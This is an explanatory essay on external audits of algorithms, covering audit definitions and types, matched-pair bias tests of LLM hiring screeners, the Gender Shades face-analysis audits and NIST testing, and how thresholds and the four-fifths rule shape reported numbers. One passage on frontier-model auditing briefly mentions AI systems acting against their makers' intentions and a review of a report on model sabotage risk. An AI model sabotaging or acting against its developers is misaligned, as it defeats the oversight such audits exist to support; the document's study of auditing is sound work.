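# External audits of AI systems: how they are designed, reported and disclosed

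## What an external audit of an algorithm is

An external audit of an algorithm is an examination of an automated system, or of the company that makes it, by people outside that company who judge it against a stated question or standard. The system might rank job applicants, set credit limits, recommend videos or answer questions in ordinary language. Its maker usually knows far more about its behaviour than the customers who buy it, the people it affects or the regulators who apply the law to it, and auditing is one way to narrow that gap. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a joint forum of four British regulators (the DRCF), describes the auditor as a party with specialist knowledge who can review a system and explain its effects to everyone else.

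Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that writers now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Two other definitions are narrower. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define an audit as a comparison of how a product behaves with clearly stated expectations. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, adds a recipient: the auditor applies specific criteria and gives the findings to the company, the public, a regulator or a court. An examiner needs a criterion, meaning a standard or threshold, to judge the system rather than only observe it, and a recipient so that someone else sees the findings.

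### What an audit is not

A company's own staff carry out internal audits. They can see the code and the data, they work near the people who can fix a fault, and their findings sometimes change what the company does. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Amazon dropped a planned recruiting tool after its own reviewers found that it disadvantaged women, a case that reached the press in 2018. But outsiders seldom regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

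A benchmark score is a measurement, such as the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. An auditor can use it as evidence, but the score alone doesn't establish what score is high enough for a given use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation measures or characterises a system, and verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, and it gives readers grounds for believing that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

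In red-teaming, a company pays or invites people to attack its system. The practice resembles penetration testing in computer security, where testers hunt for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses. A successful attack proves that the system has a vulnerability, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since the outcome depends on the attackers' skill. Auditors may include red-teaming among their tests.

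An impact assessment is wider and more open-ended than an audit. It covers the trade-offs in a system's design and the consequences of releasing it, including those for which nobody has set a standard. Raji and colleagues add that the organisation under assessment usually writes the assessment itself.

### Who the auditor is

An older set of terms classifies audits as first-, second- or third-party, but writers disagree about the last two. Everyone agrees that a company auditing its own product performs a first-party audit. Under the convention that Raji and colleagues follow, a second-party audit comes from a contractual counterparty, such as a government agency checking software it is buying, and a third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that Facebook hired to study its entrance into Myanmar,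 counts as a third party under this convention. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classes any contractor as a second party and reserves "third party" for those with no contractual tie to the company.

The hiring-software firm pymetrics paid outside researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then promoted the resulting study as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

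External audits can be grouped by how the auditor came to be involved. In an uninvited audit, journalists, academics or campaigners test a system without the company's agreement, usually through the access any customer has. In 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica tested a score that predicts reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis products, is another well-known case. In a commissioned audit, the company agrees to the examination under a contract and usually pays for it. A mandated audit is one that a law requires, such as the audits New York City has required for automated hiring tools since July 2023. These categories can overlap, since a law may require an audit but leave the company to hire the auditor.

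Auditors who are free to publish tend to have less access to the system. The researcher Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote the field survey, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that internal auditors do not disclose what they find, contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and the independent outsiders who do publish have the least access. People in the field distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as a model's intermediate reasoning or samples of its logs. White-box access covers the model's full internals, including the numerical weights that determine its behaviour.

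### The steps, with a hiring tool

An employer might use a program built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read résumés and rank applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

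An auditor starts with a question specific enough to test. "Is it fair?" is too vague, but an auditor can test whether changing only an applicant's name changes a resume-screening tool's decision. Another testable question is whether the tool picks the better-qualified candidate, which *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) calls validity and treats separately from fairness. A tool that chose at random would be unaffected by names but useless for identifying the better-qualified candidate.

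The auditor then needs a criterion. For names, it could be that two applicants who differ only in name must receive the same decision. This tests for what American lawyers call disparate treatment, which means taking a forbidden characteristic such as race into account. Another criterion compares outcomes across real groups of applicants to look for disparate impact, which means unequal outcomes even where the tool uses only seemingly neutral information. A tool can pass the first criterion and fail the second, because real applicants differ in schooling and work history as well as in name. The auditor must also decide how large a gap counts as a failure.

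A matched pair is the natural choice for the test. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes keeping every job-relevant attribute fixed, varying one thing, and testing the matching algorithm instead of the employer. Gao and colleagues did this with fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, giving 24,024 complete pairs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one candidate at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

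Only pairs with split answers reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. That is a finding: a single result, tied to one model, one set of instructions and one kind of job. It does not carry over to the other thirteen models, all more recent. None of them significantly favoured White names, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. (Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for testing so many models.) The vendor's choice of model could thus reverse the answer to the auditor's question.

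A hiring tool is also more than a bare model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited a configured screening system, with its rules and prompts in place, using 210 résumés, 14 job roles and four models. Names made little or no difference, but when the system compared two résumés side by side, their order significantly affected which one it chose. An audit that tested only names would have given the system a good result and missed this order effect, which matters a great deal in a tool used for ranking.

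The auditor then writes a report, which may stay with the company's managers, go to a regulator, or be published in full or in summary. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. The consultancy reported finding no bias, but Vecchione and colleagues note that its report gave no details of the data behind the test. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the test population resembled the people who would apply, which matters because a tool that treats one population evenly may not do so with another. HireVue was also criticized for misrepresenting the results and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

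The vendor of the ranking tool responds last. It might change the model, run every comparison in both orders, withdraw the product, say nothing, or dispute the test. Amazon disputed the test after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that its face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public-safety uses. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting, 80%. Both were right about the settings, but they disagreed about which one represented the product in use.

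### From matched applicants to frontier models

Researchers used matched pairs long before they audited algorithms. In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment in which the researcher randomly varies a characteristic of the people who apply for something and observes how real decision-makers respond. *Auditing of AI* (2024) dates the practice to the 1950s. Vecchione and colleagues trace its roots to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document discrimination. Civil rights laws did not yet protect the victims, so the groups relied mainly on information to persuade people. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests in which Black and white testers looked for homes, and the results influenced federal policy.

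Applicants who exist only on paper are easier to match exactly than human testers. In the best-known résumé study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four fictitious résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. But résumé studies miss the further discrimination that happens after the callback stage, and the community groups that had helped run the early studies largely stopped taking part.

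Researchers then turned the method on software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones, according to teaching slides from Penn HCI, a university group. A year later Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed a general programme for online platforms. They set out five designs:

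- reading the code itself
- asking users what a platform shows them
- sending the platform automated queries
- creating fake accounts, or "sock puppets"
- recruiting many real people as testers

They thought the last of these was the most promising, largely because automated access could break American computer-crime law. They also noted that housing researchers had wanted to know how common discrimination was and cared little about any particular landlord, whereas an algorithm audit usually concerns one identifiable platform, whose owner can oppose the audit.

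The newest branch deals with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The worries include cyberattacks, weapons and systems that act against their makers' intentions, and the auditor may have to examine the company as well as the product. Sending matched pairs of applicants can't show whether a company guards its model against theft, so the auditor has to read internal records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore look for precedents in financial auditing and aviation safety more than in field experiments. Practice was still limited when they surveyed it in December 2025, and most outside evaluators had only black-box access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The evaluation group METR had reviewed a report by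 the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

### Two senses of "effective"

An audit can be effective in two senses. Its result can mean what readers take it to mean, and it can lead someone to change something. The first depends on both the test and how people read the result. For example, Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to the ACLU. Even if that figure is right, it does not resolve the legal challenges in several jurisdictions over how the company obtained its photographs of faces, so a reader who takes it as general approval has misread it.

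Public claims about an algorithm can lead to change even when the evidence is unsound. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences. These anecdotes could not have established discrimination, because there was no systematic sample and there were no controls. They still led to an investigation by New York's financial regulator, which eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

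The 2004 résumé study, by contrast, found strong evidence of discrimination across the job market, but four résumés are too few to prove anything about a single employer, so no individual employer had a finding to respond to. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, still found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, though the two samples differ too much for the figures to show a trend. An audit of a named hiring tool at least identifies a vendor who can respond. Even so, people who spoke to the DRCF said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because people harmed by the system have no means of redress.

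## Choosing whom and what to audit

An auditor has to decide which companies to test, whether to name them, and which of a product's functions to examine. These decisions affect what the result means and who feels obliged to respond to it. The best-documented example is an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. In August 2018, fifteen months after those tests, Raji and Buolamwini repeated them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

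According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the project began by accident when Buolamwini was a graduate student working on an art installation that used commercial face-tracking software to follow viewers' heads. The installation worked so unreliably on darker-skinned people that the team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it in public. Buolamwini then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some detected no face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong.

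### How the researchers designed the audit

One person's photographs could not show how the products performed on people in general, or give any particular company much reason to act. Raji and Buolamwini later explained how the audit's design addressed both problems.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and named all three companies. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share, large investments in AI and public demonstrations. They added Face++ because earlier work had found that face-recognition systems from Western and Asian developers tended to do best on their developers' own populations, and they wanted to know whether the same held for gender classification. They could not test Google, which had no public gender classifier. Raji and Buolamwini argue that the public cannot put pressure on an anonymous vendor, and that an audit of a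 single named company gives its rivals little reason to react. If an auditor names several competitors together, each knows that another may fix the fault first, and journalists are more likely to cover the results.

The auditors worked independently of the companies and their competitors, which Raji and Buolamwini compare to the role of an outside financial auditor. A company could more easily dismiss a rival's findings. But the auditors were not perfectly independent. Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford but had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared, and Microsoft had the best results of the three companies. The paper states this affiliation on its first page, and nothing in it suggests that the job affected the test. Buolamwini also co-wrote the follow-up, so she helped judge the impact of her own audit.

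The researchers tested each product through its application programming interface (API), which lets a paying developer's program send photographs and receive answers. The auditor poses as a developer building a service with the product, whereas a sock puppet imitates an ordinary user. Raji and Buolamwini call this a "carrier puppet" because the developer's application can carry the model's bias to its own users. The auditor needs no more access than any customer has, and reaches the model directly, so an odd result can't come from another part of an app. Using the product as its seller intends also lowers the risk of breaking the terms of service or American computer-crime law. But the auditor doesn't see how developers handle the answers in their own applications, where they might discard uncertain ones or have a person check them.

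Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set of photographs because existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an American government set, and 7.4% of those in Adience, a set made for testing gender classifiers. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with relatively many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin-cancer risk. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because people within one racial category vary widely in appearance and the categories differ between countries.

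Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. The mix matters because a product's overall error rate is an average of its error rates for each group, weighted by the size of the group. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, 6.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. On the new set its overall error was therefore

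0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3%.

With the same error rates and the IJB-A mix of people, it would have been

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 ≈ 2.2%.

The product's overall error rate is almost three times as high on the balanced set as on the older mix, although its error rate for each group is the same. Even on the balanced set, the overall rate doesn't show that the product fails on one in five darker-skinned women.

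The other two products did worse. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any group. This result is one reason to look at skin type and gender together. Auditors who compared them separately would miss it, because they would see only that Face++'s error rate was 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men and 11.8 points higher for darker skin than for lighter skin.

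Differences in photo quality can't explain most of the gap. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set came from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones from Nordic parliaments, whose portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether this mattered using the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those portraits and nobody else. Skin colour may not explain the gap either, since darker skin could go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, as the two researchers acknowledged. IBM later reported that skin type alone had little effect on its classifier's decisions. The cause affects how an engineer should repair the product, but the darker-skinned women in the test got worse results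 whatever the cause was.

### What had changed by August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs and the same measure. They calculated each group's error by dividing the number of misclassified faces by the number for which the product gave an answer. The error gap is the highest group error minus the lowest. They had kept the test set private until then. The last column below shows the number of days from 19 December 2017, when the companies received the paper, to each company's new version.

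| Company | Named in the first audit | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 | 16.97% | 66 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.52% | 189 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | about 4.1% | 190 |
| Kairos | No | not measured | 22.5 | 22.5% | – |
| Amazon | No | not measured | 31.37 | 31.37% | – |

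The companies narrowed the gaps without making their products less accurate for any group. Overall error fell by 5.7 percentage points for Microsoft, 7.7 for IBM and 8.3 for Face++. All three products still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, however, and IBM's failed on about one in six of them.

The measure also leaves out any photograph in which a product found no face. This is sensible for isolating gender classification, but it excludes the failure that started Buolamwini's investigation. A product that stopped detecting difficult faces would score better.

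### Did naming several companies cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the companies it named to fix their products. The argument for their conclusion, and for their explanation of it, runs roughly like this:

1. In May 2017 all three products had large error gaps.
2. After the companies received the audit and the researchers published their names, all three gaps shrank within months.
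3. Amazon and Kairos, which the researchers had not named, still had gaps of about the old size.
4. Naming was the difference between the two sets of companies that mattered.
5. Naming several competitors together added to the effect, because none of them wanted to fall behind.

The measurements show that the gaps existed and that they shrank. The uneven improvement across groups is weaker evidence of a response to the audit than it seems. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and fell by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. But the error rate for lighter-skinned men had never exceeded 0.8%, so almost any improvement had to be in other groups.

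A bigger problem with the comparison to Amazon and Kairos is that nobody tested them in May 2017. To estimate the effect of naming companies, one would subtract the improvement at the unnamed companies from the improvement at the named ones over the same period, but the improvement at Amazon and Kairos is unknown. Amazon might not have improved at all, or it might have improved from a much worse starting point.

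Amazon probably improved less than Microsoft, which cut its error on darker-skinned women by about 19 points. To match that cut and finish at 31.37%, Amazon would have had to start at about 51%. A classifier can do that badly on one group if it labels most of the group as men, but 51% is higher than any error rate published in the first audit, including one product's 46.8% on women with the darkest skin type. Kairos would have needed to start at only about 42% to match Microsoft's cut, and the data can't exclude that.

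Five companies are also very few. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so even if naming had no effect and the researchers had chosen which companies to name at random, the named companies would have finished as the best three one time in ten. In fact, the researchers chose the original three partly for their market position. They added Amazon after learning that police used its face-recognition product, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the audit. Kairos is also an awkward comparison because its founder had responded to the findings in the press, yet its product still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Perhaps a company needs to see its own name before it acts, or perhaps Kairos, which was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, needed more time.

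IBM was the quickest to release a new version, but the 66 days do not measure how long it took to react to the audit. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told the MIT Media Lab that the company had worked on its new model for eight to nine months. It would therefore have started in about May or June 2017, half a year before it received the paper. Puri said that IBM had set out to address the questions Buolamwini raised and had used her benchmark, but that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". Her project dated from 2016, so IBM may have known of it earlier, though Puri did not say so. The audit could still have shaped or hastened the new version.

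Microsoft's own account fits the argument better. The company described its June 2018 update as a response to recent concerns about skin tone and gender, and linked to the *Gender Shades* project. Its team had expanded the training and test data, collected new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. Fortune (2018) reported that Megvii had not said publicly whether it would improve its product in response to the study. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources, so they would have missed a statement in the Chinese press. Megvii released its new version of Face++ one day after Microsoft's update. A company can't build and test a new model overnight, so Megvii must have done most of the work before Microsoft's announcement, even though the timing looks like rivalry.

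Even if the audit caused the improvements, it is hard to know which part of it did. Within a few months, the named companies received a private warning, a public ranking against their competitors, coverage in *The New York Times* and a demonstration of how to find the fault. Because no company received only one of these, the follow-up can't separate the effect of market pressure from that of press coverage, or show that naming three companies works better than naming one.

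The ACLU's disputed test of Amazon in the summer of 2018 is the closest available comparison, since it named a single company. VentureBeat reported that Amazon made a "significant update" to the product that November, so an improvement followed here too. But the ACLU was not the only source of pressure, since Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Amazon may also have planned the update anyway.

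The audit very probably influenced IBM and Microsoft. The main evidence is that both companies referred to it when they announced their changes. It is plausible that naming several competitors made the difference, but the evidence for that is much weaker. An auditor could test it by measuring ten or more companies at the start and naming a random half of them. However, the auditor would then have to keep quiet for months about faults in the other companies' products while people were using them, and few auditors would be comfortable doing that.

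### What a narrow audit leaves out

*Gender Shades* tested only gender classification, but the same products could also estimate age, detect smiles and, in some cases, recognise individuals. A company that responds to an audit by collecting better training data might improve all these functions, while one that works only on the audited function won't improve the others.

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks (*Saving Face*, 2020). They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of skin type and gender. Earlier auditors had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender classification, but not Clarifai. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served of the four groups.

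| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps on gender, the task auditors had named them for, while Clarifai had its largest gap on that task. Raji, Gebru and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. This comparison improves on the 2018 one by setting a company's audited task against its other tasks as well as against another company. A general difference in quality between Amazon and Clarifai could explain why Amazon did better on gender, but not why it did worse on age.

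It still has no earlier measurements. Age is also harder to estimate than gender. The researchers accepted any estimate within eight years, and the three products were right only 55% to 74% of the time, which leaves more room for a gap between groups. The groups also differed in average age, from 32 for the lighter-skinned women to 41 for the darker-skinned men, so some of the gap on age may reflect how old the celebrities were. The gaps on other tasks were not always in the expected direction. Amazon's product detected smiles best for darker-skinned women and worst for lighter-skinned men. The results are therefore consistent with narrow repair but don't prove it.

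The distinction between tasks matters most when police use the technology. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to a category. A face-recognition system compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. It can be used for verification, which compares a new photograph with one claimed identity, as in unlocking a phone, or for identification, which searches a database, as when police look for a suspect.

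Amazon's main objection to Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up audit was that it tested gender classification rather than face recognition. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud business, argued that a test of one can't be used to judge the other because they use different technology and training data. Amazon had run its own gender test on 12,000 images from six ethnic groups with the newer version of its product, and it reported no significant difference in accuracy. It had also tried face recognition on photographs from parliamentary websites and found no false matches at its recommended confidence setting. In an open letter reported by DevClass, the researchers' supporters replied that Raji and Buolamwini had never claimed to measure recognition and had wanted to show that such products need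 testing by skin type and gender together.

Wood was right that the numbers don't apply to face recognition. Many readers had assumed that they did, and Buolamwini had encouraged the broader worry when she told the MIT Media Lab that the same data-centred techniques are also used to identify criminal suspects. Only a test of face recognition itself could show whether it had a similar problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers for *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. NIST counted false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people, separately from false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of one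 person. False-negative rates usually differed between demographic groups by a factor of less than three. False-positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. At a factor of 100, a system that wrongly accepts one impostor in 10,000 from one group would accept one in 100 from another.

In the application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which supports the original audit's reason for including Face++. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men in most of the verification tests. But some developers had largely solved the problem, and a few of the identification algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives.

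NIST found demographic differences in the accuracy of many face recognition algorithms, but *Gender Shades* was not evidence of this because it tested gender classifiers. Grother and colleagues, who ran the NIST tests, complain that people widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition. The NIST tests were limited too, since developers submitted prototypes that were not necessarily the products they sold, and Amazon said its system relied too heavily on its own servers to be downloaded for outside testing. NIST also did not compare algorithms from before and after the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, so its results can't show whether the repairs to gender classifiers spread to face recognition. They show only that good results on one task don't guarantee good results on the other.

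### Narrow or wide

A narrow audit makes the problem easy to understand. An auditor can explain in one sentence that a product misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, and an engineer can start work on the problem the same day. NIST's broader audit has a supplement with more than 1,200 pages of charts. Grother and colleagues warn that averaging the results across all the algorithms would mean little, since a customer normally uses just one.

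NIST's experience also suggests that publishing results for many identifiable developers does not produce the same pressure. From 2017 it gave developers of verification algorithms data on how their error rates differed between groups, hoping they would reduce the differences. Grother and colleagues write only that this "may have happened in some cases", and explain that developers in the tests mostly wanted to lower their overall rate of false negatives. They planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false-positive rates across groups.

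A company may learn to pass a narrow audit without becoming much better at the task. Raji and Buolamwini kept their photographs private, but *Gender Shades* contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set from public websites, and IBM tested its new model on a replica it built. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that the improved products may have fitted this one set too closely, and they recommend a second balanced set as a check. The celebrity photographs later provided a partial check on Microsoft's product, which passed on gender, but they came from a public collection that any company could have trained on.

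The choice of groups has similar effects. The celebrity set was balanced by gender and skin type but contained no children, and a company could improve its score by getting better only at older darker-skinned men. None of these tests covered transgender people, although Uber's face-checking software had locked some transgender drivers out of their accounts. Adding more groups to the test set can also cause harm. Fewer photographs are available of smaller groups, so an auditor who wants equal numbers must expose a larger share of their members. In building the celebrity set, Raji, Gebru and colleagues were about twice as likely to use any given image of a Black person as one of a white person. Companies may also be tempted to use people's photographs this way when they repair a product. IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to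 appear in a face-recognition dataset.

A narrow accuracy test can also make a questionable product look acceptable. Raji, Gebru and colleagues note that gender classification can harm people even when it works as its makers intend, because it excludes those who are neither male nor female and can reinforce stereotypes. Equal error rates would not prevent these harms. Microsoft eventually decided to withdraw the function, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded.

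The right scope therefore depends on what someone will do with the result. A narrow audit of a few named competitors has a good record of exposing faults and getting them fixed, though nobody has shown which part of the method produces that effect. Such an audit is close to useless for deciding whether police should use a product unless it covers face recognition and the groups whom police are likely to search for. Some American legislative proposals nevertheless treated audits like *Gender Shades* as a possible condition for approving the technology. Raji, Gebru and colleagues, who included both *Gender Shades* authors, objected that a good result on one benchmark can't by itself justify using a product, even though a bad result can justify stopping it.

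An auditor can get some of the benefits of both by publishing one main result for a few named companies and also testing several other tasks. If the companies don't know in advance which tasks or photographs the next round will include, they have more reason to improve the whole product. Repeat rounds need continued access, which companies can withdraw. Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up, and IBM removed face recognition from its public interface in September 2019. The Algorithmic Justice League also stopped distributing the original photographs because European data-protection law now covers many of them. It instead offered the products' original answers from the 2018 paper, which researchers can reanalyse but cannot use to test a new product.

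## What an audit's numbers measure

IBM and its outside auditors published very different error rates for the same product. In 2018 IBM reported that its new gender classifier got 3.46% of darker-skinned women wrong. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the product that August, they measured 16.97%. The main reason is that the two sides counted different answers. The classifier attached a confidence score to each answer, and IBM counted only answers with a score above 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, however unsure the classifier was. (IBM also used its own replica of the photographs, which may explain some of the difference.)

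The original set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so an error rate of 16.97% means about 46 wrong answers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the classifier was more than 99% confident about 200 of these women and got seven of them wrong. Its error rate above that threshold would be 7 / 200 = 3.5%, and the count would leave out the other 70 women and the other 39 errors. A threshold affects some groups more than others. In the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 75% for darker-skinned women.

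IBM's figure suits a customer who ignores every answer below 99% and has another way of dealing with the people concerned, but it misleads a customer who uses all the answers. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers test face recognition, accuses Amazon of manipulating its results in this way, by retesting its product at a higher threshold than the default its police customers were using. A higher threshold also makes a system miss more genuine matches, so Amazon's report of no false matches at its recommended 99% setting means little without the share of genuine matches that the system missed.

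The outside auditors' error rates also leave out photographs in which a product found no face. If a product finds 90 of 100 faces and misclassifies one of them, its error rate is 1.1% of the faces it found, but 11 of the 100 people got no correct answer. On the celebrity photographs that Raji and colleagues used in 2019, Microsoft's product ranked first of three at classifying gender, with 99.94% accuracy, but last at finding faces, with a score of 93.56%. The gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people was 0.13 percentage points for classifying gender and 3.38 points for finding faces.

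An auditor who can't resolve some cases can report the range of possible results. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looked for people whose photographs appeared in both the training data and the test data of face-recognition systems. A human checker judged a sample of the suspected overlaps but could not decide some of them. If all the undecided cases were false alarms, the search was right 50.7% of the time, and if all were real overlaps, it was right 79.5% of the time.

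### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Hiring audits usually report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A (30%) and 9 of 40 from group B (22.5%). The impact ratio for group B is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had selected one more person from group B, that group's rate would be 10 / 40 = 25% and its ratio would be 0.83, which is above the threshold.

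The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines issued in 1978. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, and New York City's law on hiring tools separately requires published impact ratios.

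The four-fifths rule is a screening rule for agencies and never determined whether an employer had broken the law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists turned it into a metric, named it "disparate impact" and built it into popular software. American courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Even a significant gap is only the first step in a case, since the employer can still argue that the practice is a business necessity.

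Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the example, the tool rejects 70% of group A and 77.5% of group B. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.90, which looks much better than 0.75 although the decisions are the same. The result also depends on the comparison population. To judge whether women are under-represented among firefighters serving Brooklyn, one could compare their share of those firefighters with their share of the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. An audit of a hiring tool normally compares people who applied, so it misses anyone the employer discouraged from applying. The federal guidelines made an explicit exception for that case.

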